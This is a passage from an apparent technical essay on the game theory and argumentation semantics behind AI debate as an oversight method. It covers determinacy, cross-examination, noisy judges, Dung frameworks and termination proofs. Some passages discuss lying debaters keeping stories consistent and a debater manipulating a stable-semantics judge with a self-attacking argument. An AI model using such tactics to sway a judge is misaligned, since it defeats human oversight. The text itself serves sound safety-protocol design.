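The choice of rule matters only where the two fixed points differ, and adding one checkable claim can remove the difference. Let H be the claim that the letter's watermark dates from the merchant's lifetime, and suppose the letter is genuine only if H holds, so that the argument for Q becomes P, H ⇒ Q. The judge checks the watermark and finds that H is false. The opponent's attractor now contains H, then P, H ⇒ Q, then Q, then P and S. The opponent wins all of these under every rule, because the opponent can always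 steer the debate to the watermark. The proponent still wins R by arguing from A. If the judge could instead confirm the diary independently, P, Q and S would all join the proponent's attractor. The rule for endless play therefore decides only disputes in which neither debater can force the debate out of the circle and win.

The rule also determines who wins a dispute that involves an infinite regress. In Demski's argument that 2 + 2 = 5, each false sum is supported by only one argument, which rests on the next false sum, so neither player has a choice. If endless play counts against the opponent, a proponent of 2 + 2 = 5 wins without taking an invalid step.

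### Endless games in general

Endless games can also arise without graphs. For example, a judge might decide an endless exchange by some feature of the whole transcript, such as whether the proponent returned to the ledger infinitely often. In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart asked which games of this kind are determined. In a Gale-Stewart game, two players take turns choosing moves forever, and a rule awards each infinite sequence of moves to one of them.

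The Gale-Stewart theorem covers every rule under which one player's wins are always settled after finitely many moves. Mathematicians call the set of such wins open. Suppose the proponent is that player and has no winning strategy at the start. Then the opponent can answer any opening with a reply that still leaves the proponent without a winning strategy. If some opening had no such reply, the proponent could win by playing it and then answering each reply correctly. The opponent makes such a reply every time. If the proponent still won, the win would be settled after finitely many moves, and from that position the proponent would have a winning strategy because any further moves would win. But the opponent never lets the debate reach such a position, so the opponent wins.

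This repeats the reasoning about unlabelled positions without assuming that the graph is finite. If endless play counts as a loss for the proponent, the proponent can win only after finitely many moves, so the theorem applies. If endless play counts as a loss for the opponent, the theorem applies with the players exchanged. A game with draws can be treated as two games without draws, one that counts draws as losses for the proponent and another that counts them as wins. If the proponent loses the first and wins the second, the original game is a draw.

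In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) prove a similar theorem for a game much closer to debate. A proponent and an opponent take turns adding finitely many arguments to those they already hold, and neither may hold two arguments that attack each other. The opponent has to attack something the proponent holds, and the proponent has to answer every attack. An endless exchange counts as a win for the proponent. To prove that one player can always force a win, Andrews et al. label the finished disputes and work backwards, repeating the process infinitely often where necessary. They then count every position that never gets a label as a win for the proponent.

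In 1975 Donald Martin proved that a Gale-Stewart game is determined whenever its rule is Borel. A rule is Borel if one can build it from conditions settled by a finite part of the transcript, using "not" and joining up to countably many conditions at a time with "and" or "or". For example, "the proponent loses if some claim comes up infinitely often" is Borel, because it means the proponent loses if there is some claim that, for every number n, comes up again after statement n. *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) covers many winning conditions, all of which are simple Borel rules.

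Undetermined games exist, but nobody can describe the verdict rule of one in the way a debate designer would have to. Blumensath gives the standard construction. Two players take turns saying 0 or 1 forever. Each player has as many strategies as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The construction goes through all of these strategies in an order where fewer than that many come before any given one. For each of the first player's strategies, it picks a play that is consistent with the strategy and hasn't yet been picked, and awards that play to the second player. It does the same for the second player's strategies with the roles exchanged. There is always a play left to pick, because each strategy allows as many different plays as there are infinite sequences, and fewer than that have been used. Every strategy therefore loses at least one play consistent with it, so neither player has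 a winning strategy.

The construction needs the axiom of choice, which guarantees that the list exists but gives no way to write it down. Set theorists have also shown that, if certain strong axioms about infinity are consistent, one can't prove without the axiom of choice that any game with these moves is undetermined. Some precisely definable rules aren't Borel, and Andrews and colleagues mention games whose winner depends on the chosen model of set theory. But such rules are very different from any a judge would apply to a debate. A debate designer who uses Borel rules doesn't need to worry about undetermined games.

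### Why the players need no memory

In the graph game, the winner can follow a table that lists one move for each position. In the proponent's table, the move at A is to cite the ledger page, and the move at R is to argue from A. In the opponent's table, the move is to question P whenever the proponent argues for S. Neither player has to remember earlier moves, because the available moves depend only on the current position, and the verdict depends only on how the debate continues from there.

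The table must contain the right entries. Suppose A could also rest on R, so the proponent at A may cite either the ledger or the merchant's visit to Lisbon. Both A and R are winning positions. But a proponent who defends A with R and R with A stays in winning positions forever without winning, and loses if endless play counts against the proponent. The proponent can avoid this by always picking the argument that joined the attractor earliest, because each exchange then brings the debate closer to a checkable claim.

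Other rules do require memory. In one of Blumensath's examples, a player at a single position has two moves, both of which lead back to that position, and wins by making each of them infinitely often. A table with one entry makes the same move forever and loses. A player who remembers the last move can alternate and win. (Parity conditions, a family of rules that are useful for describing sound circular arguments, never require memory.)

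When a debate holds players to what they said earlier, each position has to include that history, which can make it harder to determine who wins. In Andrews and colleagues' game, what a player may say depends on everything the player has already said. With n arguments, there are up to 2ⁿ sets that a player might hold. The finite version of the game ends within n moves, but they prove that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Deciding who wins the graph game takes only linear time because the allowed moves don't depend on how the players reached the current position.

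### Statements made at the same time

Zermelo's argument fails when the players move at the same time. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. No fixed choice wins against every choice by the other player, so neither player has a winning strategy. But if the players may toss their coins, each can guarantee a one-half chance of winning. A game has a value v for the proponent if the proponent can guarantee a winning probability of v and the opponent can prevent anything higher, so matching pennies has a value of one half. John von Neumann published a theorem in 1928 showing that every finite win-or-lose game has a value.

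Suppose the proponent and the opponent hand in sealed statements about the merchant's papers. The proponent rests the case on either the diary or the letter, and the opponent prepares a rebuttal of one of them. If the opponent picks the document the proponent relied on, the rebuttal always succeeds against the diary and succeeds half the time against the letter. If the opponent picks the other document, the proponent wins. The proponent's best strategy is to rely on the diary with probability 1/3. The proponent then wins with probability 2/3 if the opponent rebuts the diary, and with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3 if the opponent rebuts the letter. The opponent can hold the proponent to 2/3 by rebutting the diary with probability 1/3. So the value of the game is 2/3, and the outcome of any one debate depends partly on chance.

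In Kovařík and Carey's general model of AI debate, the debaters choose their answers at the same time and then argue in turn. Once both answers are fixed, the argument is a game with perfect information, which has a value. Debaters who expect perfect play in the argument can therefore treat the choice of answers as a table of payoffs. Choosing answers simultaneously doesn't make the argument harder to analyze, but the debaters may need to randomize over answers.

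When debaters move simultaneously and the debate can go on forever, there may be no best way to randomize. Suppose that in each round the proponent either rests the case or keeps talking, while the opponent either uses the only available audit or saves it. If the proponent rests during the audit, the opponent wins. If the proponent rests without an audit, or the opponent audits while the proponent keeps talking, the proponent wins. Otherwise they play another round, and the proponent loses if play never ends. A proponent who rests with probability 1% in each round wins with probability at least 99%, and resting with probability 0.1% raises this to at least 99.9%. But no strategy guarantees a win with probability 100%, because the opponent could audit in the first round where the proponent might rest, and a proponent who never rests loses if the opponent never audits.

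*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) studies games like this one, where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to avoid it. The player avoiding the target has an optimal strategy that needs no memory, but the other may only have strategies that get arbitrarily close to the game's value. The rule for endless play also matters, because if it favored the proponent in the audit game, the proponent could be certain to win by continuing to talk.

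### Information that one debater lacks

Cross-examination deliberately hides information from the debater being questioned. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a version in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a debater, none of which can see what the others said. For a language model, this only requires removing the earlier messages from the context. The separation makes it harder for a lying debater to keep its story consistent across copies.

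Backward induction no longer works, because it requires choosing a move separately for each position, while a copy has to give the same answer in all positions that look the same to it. The game may not even have a value. Suppose that two copies of the proponent each say whether the diary or the letter came first, and the opponent guesses their answer in advance. The proponent wins if the copies agree and the guess is wrong. If the copies can share a coin toss beforehand, the proponent wins half the time and the game has a value of 1/2. If each copy has to toss its own coin, they agree only half the time, and the proponent can guarantee a win probability of no more than 1/4. But the opponent still can't hold the proponent below 1/2, because whatever strategy the opponent chooses for guessing, the copies could both give a fixed answer that beats it at least half the time. The game therefore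 has no value when the copies can't share their randomness.

Hidden information doesn't always prevent a sure win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can always win a particular debate with cross-examination if the judge's answers are never random. Debater A writes out every step of a computation, debater B points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. They prove the result by constructing the honest strategies, not by citing a general theorem about determined games. The proof also relies on the computation having a definite length, with each step depending on earlier ones, and the historian's two documents don't have such an order.

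### A judge who errs at random

A judge who sometimes makes random mistakes acts like a third player who moves at random, and Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a judge who interrupts the debate in a similar way. In a debate with a last move, backward induction still works, but it labels each transcript with the proponent's probability of winning instead of the winner's name. The proponent picks the move with the highest probability, the opponent picks the move with the lowest, and the judge's random moves give a weighted average. If the judge reads the ledger correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise rules for the opponent, the proponent wins R with probability 0.9.

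Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two probability thresholds instead of requiring a guaranteed win. In their debate with a random judge, the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 when debater A is honest, and accepts a false one with probability at most 2/5 when debater B is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. If each debate has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

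Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Debater A excludes a study and estimates that 3/4 of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If debater B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. This works only if small errors in the estimated probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion, so the theorem requires a bound on how sensitive the whole computation is to those errors. The number of human judgments grows with the square of that bound. The theorem doesn't cover a judge who is reliably wrong about some questions, and the researchers leave that case open.

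Random errors might seem to solve the problem of endless play, since a judge who might stop at any moment will eventually do so. But suppose that at each move around the loop of diary and letter, the judge loses patience with probability δ and then finds for the proponent with probability b. The proponent's chance v of winning satisfies

v = δb + (1 − δ)v,

so v = b, however patient the judge is. A judge who leans towards the proponent when tired behaves much like the rule that favors the proponent in endless play. The judge's habits have taken the place of the explicit rule.

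### What the winner proves

Andrews and colleagues count endless play as a win for the proponent because, in their game, the proponent has answered every attack. This rule suits their stated aim, which is to model whether a position is plausible, not whether one can prove it. In AI debate, a win is supposed to indicate that an answer is true, which favors a different rule, at least for one of the two verdicts. If endless play counts as a loss for the proponent, the proponent can win only grounded claims, and these are true as long as every argument in the graph is valid and the judge checks correctly.

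But a win for the opponent then proves very little. Suppose one historian claims that a diary is genuine, another claims that it is a forgery, and each can support their claim only with a circular argument. Whoever is the proponent loses, so the verdict depends on which claim the judge picks for debate.

No other rule for endless play avoids this difficulty. The debaters have the same moves whether the diary is genuine or forged, so a rule based only on the moves must give the same verdict in both cases. A win for either debater would be the wrong verdict in one case, and a draw would leave the judge without an answer in both.

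## Arguments that attack one another in circles

When one historian calls the diary genuine and another calls it a forgery, each argument counts against the other. The graph game left this out, because its opponent could question a premise but couldn't put forward a rival argument. Demski worried that a dishonest debater would put forward rival arguments. Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* introduced a model that draws an arrow from each argument to the ones it attacks and ignores almost everything else about them. Its theorems hold for abstract graphs, so to apply them to AI debate, we have to assume that the debaters and the judge agree about which arguments attack which. In practice, debaters will often argue about that too.

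### Attack and defense

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. She says that her government can't negotiate with his because his doesn't recognize hers (argument i). He answers that hers doesn't recognize his either (j). These two arguments attack each other, since each blames the other side. She adds that his is a terrorist government (k), which would excuse hers for not recognizing it. So k attacks j, and if he has no answer to k, she has the last word and wins.

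Dung makes the idea of the last word precise with three definitions. Let S be a set of arguments.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every attacker of x, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The defense function D maps a set of arguments S to the set D(S) of all arguments that S defends. Attack arrows would have made the support operator non-monotone, but D is monotone because S defends an argument by attacking all its attackers, which involves two layers of attack. If N(S) is the set of arguments that no member of S attacks, then adding arguments to S can only shrink N(S). Dung shows that D(S) = N(N(S)), and applying N twice reverses this effect, so adding arguments to S never removes any from D(S).

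The Knaster-Tarski theorem therefore gives D a least and a greatest fixed point. The greatest isn't much use to a judge. If only i and j are on the table, D({i, j}) = {i, j}, and the judge would have to accept both sides of the quarrel. Dung avoids this by considering only conflict-free sets, and he defines four kinds of extension, or set of arguments that someone might reasonably accept together:

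- A complete extension is a conflict-free fixed point of D.
- The grounded extension is the least fixed point of D.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. A framework always has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. A semantics is a rule for choosing among these sets. The grounded semantics suits a skeptic, who accepts only the arguments they must, given the attacks, while the preferred semantics suits someone willing to hold any position they can defend.

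In the war example, D(∅) = {k}, D({k}) = {i, k}, and D({i, k}) = {i, k}. The grounded extension is {i, k}, so she wins.

### Chains, pairs and triangles

Three small frameworks show how the semantics can differ.

| Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| a → b → a | ∅ | {a} or {b} | {a} or {b} |
| a → b → c → a | ∅ | ∅ | none |

The holiday debate contains a chain in which c is the case for Bali, b is the objection that the passport won't arrive in time, and a is the reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Nothing attacks a, so every semantics accepts it. Since a defeats b, every semantics accepts c as well.

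Dung illustrates a pair of arguments that attack each other with a standard example about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. A skeptic accepts neither argument, while someone who follows the preferred semantics may accept either one, but not both. As with support loops, each further independent pair doubles the number of preferred extensions, and the grounded extension stays empty.

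Dung illustrates the triangle with three people, p₁, p₂ and p₃. p₁ most wants to marry p₂, p₂ most wants to marry p₃, and p₃ most wants to marry p₁. Each possible couple is an argument. The couple p₂p₃ attacks p₁p₂, because p₂ would leave p₁ for p₃. Likewise, p₃p₁ attacks p₂p₃, and p₁p₂ attacks p₃p₁. Only p₃p₁ could defend p₁p₂ against p₂p₃, but p₁p₂ attacks p₃p₁. The same problem arises for the other two couples, so the only admissible set is the empty one, which isn't stable because it attacks nothing.

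Some logicians had assumed that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a mistake. Dung replies that his description of the triangle contains no mistake, since love triangles exist. He also gives an example from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined solutions of cooperative games, and Dung proves that these solutions are the stable extensions of a certain framework. They expected every game to have a solution, but about twenty years later a ten-person game was found that has none. Games without a solution can describe sensible economies.

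When each argument in a ring attacks the next and nothing else attacks any of them, the outcome depends on whether the number of arguments is even or odd. If it is even, the judge can accept every other argument, and there are two ways to do this. If it is odd, alternating around the ring brings the judge back to the first argument with the opposite verdict. Dung proves a more general result. One argument is controversial with respect to another if it can reach the other both by an odd number of attacks, which counts against the other, and by an even number, which defends it. If there is no endless sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before, then every preferred extension is stable. In a finite framework, such a sequence would have to return to an earlier argument, which would produce an odd cycle. So a finite framework with no odd cycles has at least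 one stable extension.

An odd cycle doesn't prevent a debate from having a determined winner if some accepted argument breaks the cycle by attacking one of its members. If an unattacked argument d attacks a in the triangle, then a is defeated, so b stands and defeats c. The false watermark broke the circle of diary and letter in much the same way.

An unbroken odd cycle, however, can prevent a judge from reaching a verdict even on an unrelated question. A stable extension must attack every argument outside it, so one such cycle can leave the whole debate without a stable extension. A debater could also easily manipulate a judge who relied on stable extensions. Suppose a and b attack each other, and a debater who favors b introduces a nonsensical argument c that attacks itself and that b also attacks. Then {a} is no longer stable, because it doesn't attack c, and {b} is the only stable extension,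 although nobody has given a new reason to doubt a. The grounded extension remains empty.

The choice is harder when all the preferred extensions agree on a claim and the skeptic still abstains. Suppose one witness says that the merchant was in Porto on a certain day and another says that he was in Madrid. Their claims attack each other, and both attack the claim that he was in Lisbon. The Lisbon claim attacks the claim that a deed signed in Lisbon that day is a forgery. Every preferred extension includes one witness's claim and the forgery claim, but the grounded extension is empty. Whether a judge should accept the forgery claim depends on whether both witnesses might be wrong, which the graph doesn't show.

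### Having the last word as a game

Suppose a player faces an argument and has to answer it with one that attacks it. The other player must then answer that argument, and so on, and a player who has no answer loses. Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, put the rule for this kind of game next to the rule for defeating an argument:

- x is defeated if some y attacks x and y is not defeated.
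- x is won if some move leads from x to y and y is not won.

These two rules differ only in their terms and in the direction of their arrows. Each had a long history in its own field, and Ludäscher and Xia knew of no earlier work that discussed both.

We can find the grounded extension by labelling arguments in rounds, as we did with the positions on the historian's graph. An argument is labelled "in" once all its attackers are "out", so an unattacked argument is "in" immediately. An argument is labelled "out" once an "in" argument attacks it. Any argument that never gets a label is "undecided". If both sides play their best, the player who has to answer an argument loses if it is "in", wins if it is "out", and draws if it is "undecided". The player who must answer "an expedited passport takes two weeks" has nothing to say and loses, so the judge accepts the argument.

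Ludäscher and Xia point out that the labels also explain the verdict. The explanation of a win or a loss consists of the winning replies at won positions and all the replies at lost positions. For a draw, it consists of the moves that keep the game drawn. Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher (2024), in *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications*, develop these explanations further and apply them to argumentation frameworks. In principle, a debater could use the explanation of a draw to show the judge why neither side can win.

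Another way to compute the labels, which Dung takes from the philosopher John Pollock, shows where the draws come from. Level 0 contains every argument, and each later level contains the arguments that nothing in the previous level attacks. For the chain a → b → c, the levels are {a, b, c}, {a}, and then {a, c} from there on. For two arguments that attack each other, the levels alternate forever between containing both and containing neither. In a finite framework, the odd-numbered levels grow until they reach the grounded extension, while the even-numbered levels shrink to the greatest fixed point of D. The undecided arguments are those in the greatest fixed point but not in the grounded extension. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) likewise identifies a game's drawn positions as the gap between two fixed points. On the historian's graph, too, the draws were the claims in the greatest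 fixed point but not the least.

### When every exchange comes to an end

Dung calls a framework well-founded if it has no endless sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before. A finite framework is well-founded exactly when it has no attack cycles. He proves that a well-founded framework has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable.

To prove it, suppose that the grounded extension G is not stable. Then there is an argument x outside G that G doesn't attack. Since G doesn't defend x, x has an attacker y that G doesn't attack. And y is not in G either, because G doesn't attack x. So y, like x, is outside G and not attacked by G, which means it has such an attacker too, and so on forever. If the framework has no endless sequence of attacks, G must therefore be stable. Every complete extension contains G and can't contain anything more, because G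 attacks everything outside it. So G is the only complete extension.

If every exchange in the game must eventually end, there are no draws, and each argument is either won or lost for the player who must answer it. This holds even when no single limit on length applies to all exchanges. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the triangle with an outside attacker contains a cycle and still has no draws.

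In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated the requirements for a piece of software, with each agent responsible for a quality such as safety or efficiency. Critiques attacked proposals, and refinements attacked both the critiques and the proposals. When the agents negotiated only in pairs, the attack graphs had no cycles, and the grounded and preferred semantics gave the same results. When the system also allowed attacks between arguments from different pairs, cycles appeared and the two semantics gave different results.

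If two debaters in an AI debate repeat arguments a and b at each other until time runs out, neither side has won. To see this, the judge has to recognize a repeated argument as the same point in the graph. If the judge treats each repetition as a new argument, every statement attacks an earlier one and the graph has no cycles. Nothing attacks the last copy, so the judge wrongly declares whoever spoke last the winner.

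### Logic programs

Computer scientists arrived at the same three labels while working on logic programs. A logic program is a list of rules such as "x holds if y holds and z doesn't", where "z doesn't" means that z can't be derived. The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" create the same problem as two arguments that attack each other. *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) gives each statement the value true, false or undefined. Dung proves that these values match the grounded extension of a framework built from the program.

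Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, gives a small example based on the game. One move leads from position c to position d, where the next player is stuck. The other two moves lead from a to b and from b back to a. The well-founded semantics makes "c is won" true, "d is won" false, and the corresponding statements about a and b undefined. A rival approach, the stable model semantics, allows only true and false. It has two models here, one in which a is won and b is lost, and one in which the reverse holds. Neither model describes the game correctly, because a and b are draws. *Logica-TGD* (2025) notes that, in general, such a program may have no stable model, one or several, and that none need agree with the game's solution.

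### Support cycles in terms of attack

The diary and the letter can be written as a logic program with the rules "P if Q" and "Q if P". Dung has two ways of turning a program into an argumentation framework, and they give different results for these rules. For each statement h, both add an argument "not h", which stands unless another argument establishes h.

In one translation, an argument must be a finite derivation whose only assumptions are that certain statements don't hold. Deriving P requires Q, and deriving Q requires P, so there is no argument for either. Nothing attacks "not P", so the grounded extension contains it. An infinite regress also produces no argument, since the derivation would never finish. This translation matches the well-founded semantics, where P is false.

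In the other translation, each rule is an argument by itself, even if no one has established its premise. The argument Q ⇒ P attacks "not P", which attacks P ⇒ Q, which attacks "not Q", which attacks Q ⇒ P. The support cycle has become an attack cycle of length four, and because that length is even, there are two stable extensions. One accepts the diary and the letter, and the other rejects both. The grounded extension is empty, so P is undecided.

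These correspond to two of the rules for endless play. Requiring finite derivations makes the proponent lose when the arguments go in a circle, and treating each rule as an argument makes the debate a draw. A judge who requires finite derivations has to read "not P" as "nobody has established that the diary is genuine". Reading it as "the diary is a forgery" would treat a lack of evidence that the diary is genuine as evidence that it is forged.

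Most frameworks that include support require each chain of support to have a starting point. In evidential frameworks, a special argument represents evidence, and any other argument counts only if a chain of support leads to it from that special argument. No such chain leads to the diary or the letter, so neither counts, even as an attack on another argument. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a finite derivation from assumptions, and opponents attack the assumptions. Circular support doesn't produce an argument in this framework unless the rules allow the historian to assume P.

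A judge might also want to distinguish a claim that lacks support from one that is caught in a deadlock. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) makes this distinction in LARA, a language for recording research claims so that a program can check their support. The checker applies grounded semantics and marks each claim as justified, defeated, contested or a gap. A claim is contested if none of the arguments for it is accepted but at least one is undecided, and it is a gap if there is no complete argument for it. In the paper's main example, a claim that a method improves accuracy is a gap until its author answers a required question about whether the result generalizes. The answer completes the argument for the claim, but an earlier failed experiment defeats that argument. He and Liu stress that these labels describe the case someone has made for a claim, not whether the claim is true.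 In AI debate, a judge who can't decide could use the distinction to report whether the debaters should look for more evidence or answer an objection.

### The liar and the truth-teller

Philosophers have studied two sentences that behave like the shortest possible circles. The liar, L, is the sentence "L is false". The truth-teller, T, is "T is true". Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth assigns truth values in stages. At the start, sentences about truth have no value. "Snow is white" is true, so "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and so on. The process ends at a least fixed point. A sentence is grounded if it has a value there, and neither L nor T has one.

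T and L differ in the other fixed points. T can consistently be true or false there, but L can't be either, because each value would force the opposite one.

If every sentence has the form "x₁, …, xₙ are all false", Kripke's stages match the labelling of arguments exactly. Such a sentence is true if all the xᵢ are false, and false if at least one is true. These are the rules for "in" and "out" when each xᵢ attacks the sentence. The least fixed point is then the grounded labelling, and the fixed points correspond to the complete extensions. L is an argument that attacks itself, which is an odd cycle of length one. T behaves like either member of a pair of sentences that each have the form "the other sentence is false", which is an even cycle of length two. An odd cycle, like the liar, therefore can't be decided consistently, while an even cycle, like the truth-teller, can be decided in two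 ways, with no reason to choose between them.

T can be written as a program with one rule, "T if T". Kripke's theory and the translation that treats each rule as an argument both leave T without a value, while the well-founded semantics makes it false. The same choice arises with a diary that opens with "everything in this diary is true". A judge could ignore the sentence or hold that the diary has failed to prove its accuracy, and neither would be a logical mistake.

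### Who may repeat an argument

Players can go on answering each other's arguments forever, so researchers have looked for dialogue games that always end when the framework is finite and still produce the right verdict. Vreeswijk and Prakken described such games in *Credulous and sceptical argument games for preferred semantics* (2000), as did Modgil and Caminada in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2009). The proponent states an argument, and then each player must attack something the other has said. The games differ mainly in who may repeat an argument.

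In the game for grounded semantics, the opponent may repeat arguments but the proponent may not. The proponent can force a win exactly when the first argument is in the grounded extension. If it is, the proponent can always answer with an argument that was labelled "in" in an earlier round of the labelling than the proponent's previous argument. There are only finitely many earlier rounds, so the opponent eventually has no reply. If the first argument isn't in the grounded extension, the opponent can always choose an attacker that the extension doesn't attack, and the proponent eventually runs out of new arguments.

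In the game for preferred semantics, only the proponent may repeat arguments. The proponent may not use two arguments that conflict, and the opponent may attack any argument the proponent has made so far. The proponent can force a win exactly when some preferred extension contains the first argument. If one does, the proponent can win by taking every answer from it. Conversely, if the proponent wins against every attack, the arguments used form a conflict-free set that attacks all its attackers, so some preferred extension contains them all.

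The rule about repetition can change who wins, as in this dispute between two experts. Let a be the argument that the diary's handwriting matches the merchant's. The first expert says that the handwriting doesn't match and that the second expert is incompetent (b). The second expert says that the first is incompetent (c). So b attacks a and c, and c attacks b. Under the grounded rules, the proponent plays a, the opponent b, the proponent c, and the opponent b again. The proponent can't repeat c and loses. Under the preferred rules, the opponent can't repeat b after the proponent plays c, so the proponent wins. Both results match the extensions, since a is in the preferred extension {a, c} but the grounded extension is empty.

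The proponent loses both games on a triangle, where a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. In the preferred game, the proponent starts with a and the opponent answers with c. The only reply to c is b, which the proponent can't use because it conflicts with a. Without the ban on holding conflicting arguments, the proponent could go around the triangle as often as necessary and win. The ban matters as much as the rule about repetition, and an AI debate with only one of these rules would reward a debater for contradicting itself.

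When two historians only contradict each other, whichever one is the proponent wins the preferred game and loses the grounded game. Neither game's rule about repetition ends an infinite regress.

### Answers that depend on the attack

The preferred game requires the proponent to have a single consistent defense against every attack, even when the attacks contradict one another. Andrews and colleagues object to this with an example using characters from the board game Clue. Miss Scarlett says she wasn't at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard claims he saw her leave the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr. Green claims he saw her leave by the east exit. Mrs. White says Mustard was with her in the lounge all evening, and Professor Plum says Green was with him in the study, so each accusation has an answer. But White also says Plum was in the lounge, and Plum says White was in the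 study, so Scarlett can't rely on both.

No admissible set contains Scarlett's claim, and she loses under the preferred rules. But Mustard and Green can't both be right, and if an accuser had to choose one of them, Scarlett would have a consistent answer. Andrews and colleagues call a claim tenable if the proponent can win when the opponent must also be consistent. They define three versions. Static tenability covers one attack and one answer. Strong tenability covers a whole exchange in which the opponent may leave their own arguments undefended. Plain tenability requires both players to defend what they have said.

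Every argument in an admissible set is tenable, and so are both arguments in a mutual attack. The arguments in an isolated triangle are not tenable, because the first attack forces the proponent into a contradiction. Tenability therefore doesn't decide between the two historians, but it keeps a debater from winning by switching between incompatible objections.

The number of arguments a player may add per turn can also change the winner. Andrews and colleagues prove that limiting players to one argument at a time makes no difference for strong tenability, but it can for plain tenability. In one of their examples, the opponent wins by playing two attacks together but loses after playing either one first, because the opponent must then defend that attack against a counterattack and loses the chance to play the other. A debate protocol that limits each turn to one argument could therefore favor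 the proponent.

### Infinite frameworks

In a finite framework, a computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time. In an infinite framework, labelling may have to continue even after infinitely many rounds. Suppose an argument w has infinitely many attackers x₁, x₂, x₃, ..., and it takes n rounds to defeat xₙ. Every attacker goes out after finitely many rounds, but w can go in only after all of those rounds. In the game, a player answering w picks some xₙ and loses in finitely many moves, but can make the game as long as they like by choosing a larger n. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) determines exactly how far this process can extend and proves that deciding whether the grounded extension contains an argument is as complex as it could be.

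The problem is easier if each argument has only finitely many attackers. Dung showed that the defense function is then continuous, so every accepted argument is reached after finitely many rounds. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) classifies the problem as Σ⁰₁-complete. This means a program can confirm any accepted argument if it runs for long enough, but no program can reliably recognize the arguments that aren't accepted.

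Andrews and colleagues prove that one player can always force a win, even in infinite frameworks, and that the winner doesn't depend on the chosen model of set theory. They also prove that an infinite set of arguments can fail even the static test although every finite part of it is strongly tenable, so finite exchanges can be a poor guide to an infinite position.

A simple framework shows how this can happen. Suppose w attacks a, and infinitely many arguments x₁, x₂, x₃, … attack w. Each xₙ also has a rival yₙ, and the two attack each other. Someone who holds a and finitely many of the y's can answer w with an xₙ whose rival they don't hold, but if they hold all the y's, they have no consistent answer to w.

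In a modified framework, each yₙ attacks xₙ but xₙ doesn't attack back. Nothing attacks the y's, so the grounded extension contains all of them and also w, which defeats a. Yet a passes the static test, because the opponent can put forward w and only finitely many y's, and the proponent can always answer with an xₙ whose yₙ the opponent left out. Andrews and colleagues give a more elaborate example with the same result. A debater with an endless supply of bad rebuttals could therefore survive any debate of one attack and one answer. If the opponent gets another turn, the proponent has already committed to a particular xₙ, and the opponent wins by playing yₙ.

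## Ranking functions as proof that an argument comes to an end

The number of turns a debate needs depends on how far the claim is from something that settles it. On the historian's graph, the step at which a position joined the proponent's attractor measured this distance. Such numbers can also serve as evidence that the argument must end, because a judge who has never seen the whole graph can check them one step at a time. Programmers have used the same method since 1949 to show that a program will stop.

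### A quantity that keeps falling

In a June 1949 talk at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Alan Turing asked how one person could check a program that another had written. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing starts with the sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has only the numbers and the total must check everything in one sitting, because of the carries. If the author also supplies the total of each column, the checker can test the columns separately and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help in the same way, by stating what should be true at certain points in the program, so that the checker could test each statement separately and in any order.

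Such statements don't show that the program ever stops, so Turing asks the programmer for one more thing, a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. His example program computes n! using only additions, with one loop inside another. If r counts the rounds of the outer loop, s counts the rounds of the inner one, and k is a small number that marks the current place in the program, the quantity is

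2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k.

Some steps lower only k. When r goes up by 1, the first term falls by 2⁸⁰ while the other two together rise by 2⁴⁰ + 4, so the total still falls. Turing adds that the programmer can choose a quantity that is also an upper bound on the remaining running time.

Floyd (1967) generalizes the method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. He draws a program as a flowchart and attaches to each arrow a function of the program's variables, with values in a well-ordered set. A set is well-ordered if every nonempty subset has a least member, which means it has no infinite decreasing sequence. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well-ordered, but the positive fractions aren't, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on keeps decreasing forever. If every command lowers the function's value, the program must stop. Floyd remarks that this proves "a global property of a flowchart,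 by local arguments".

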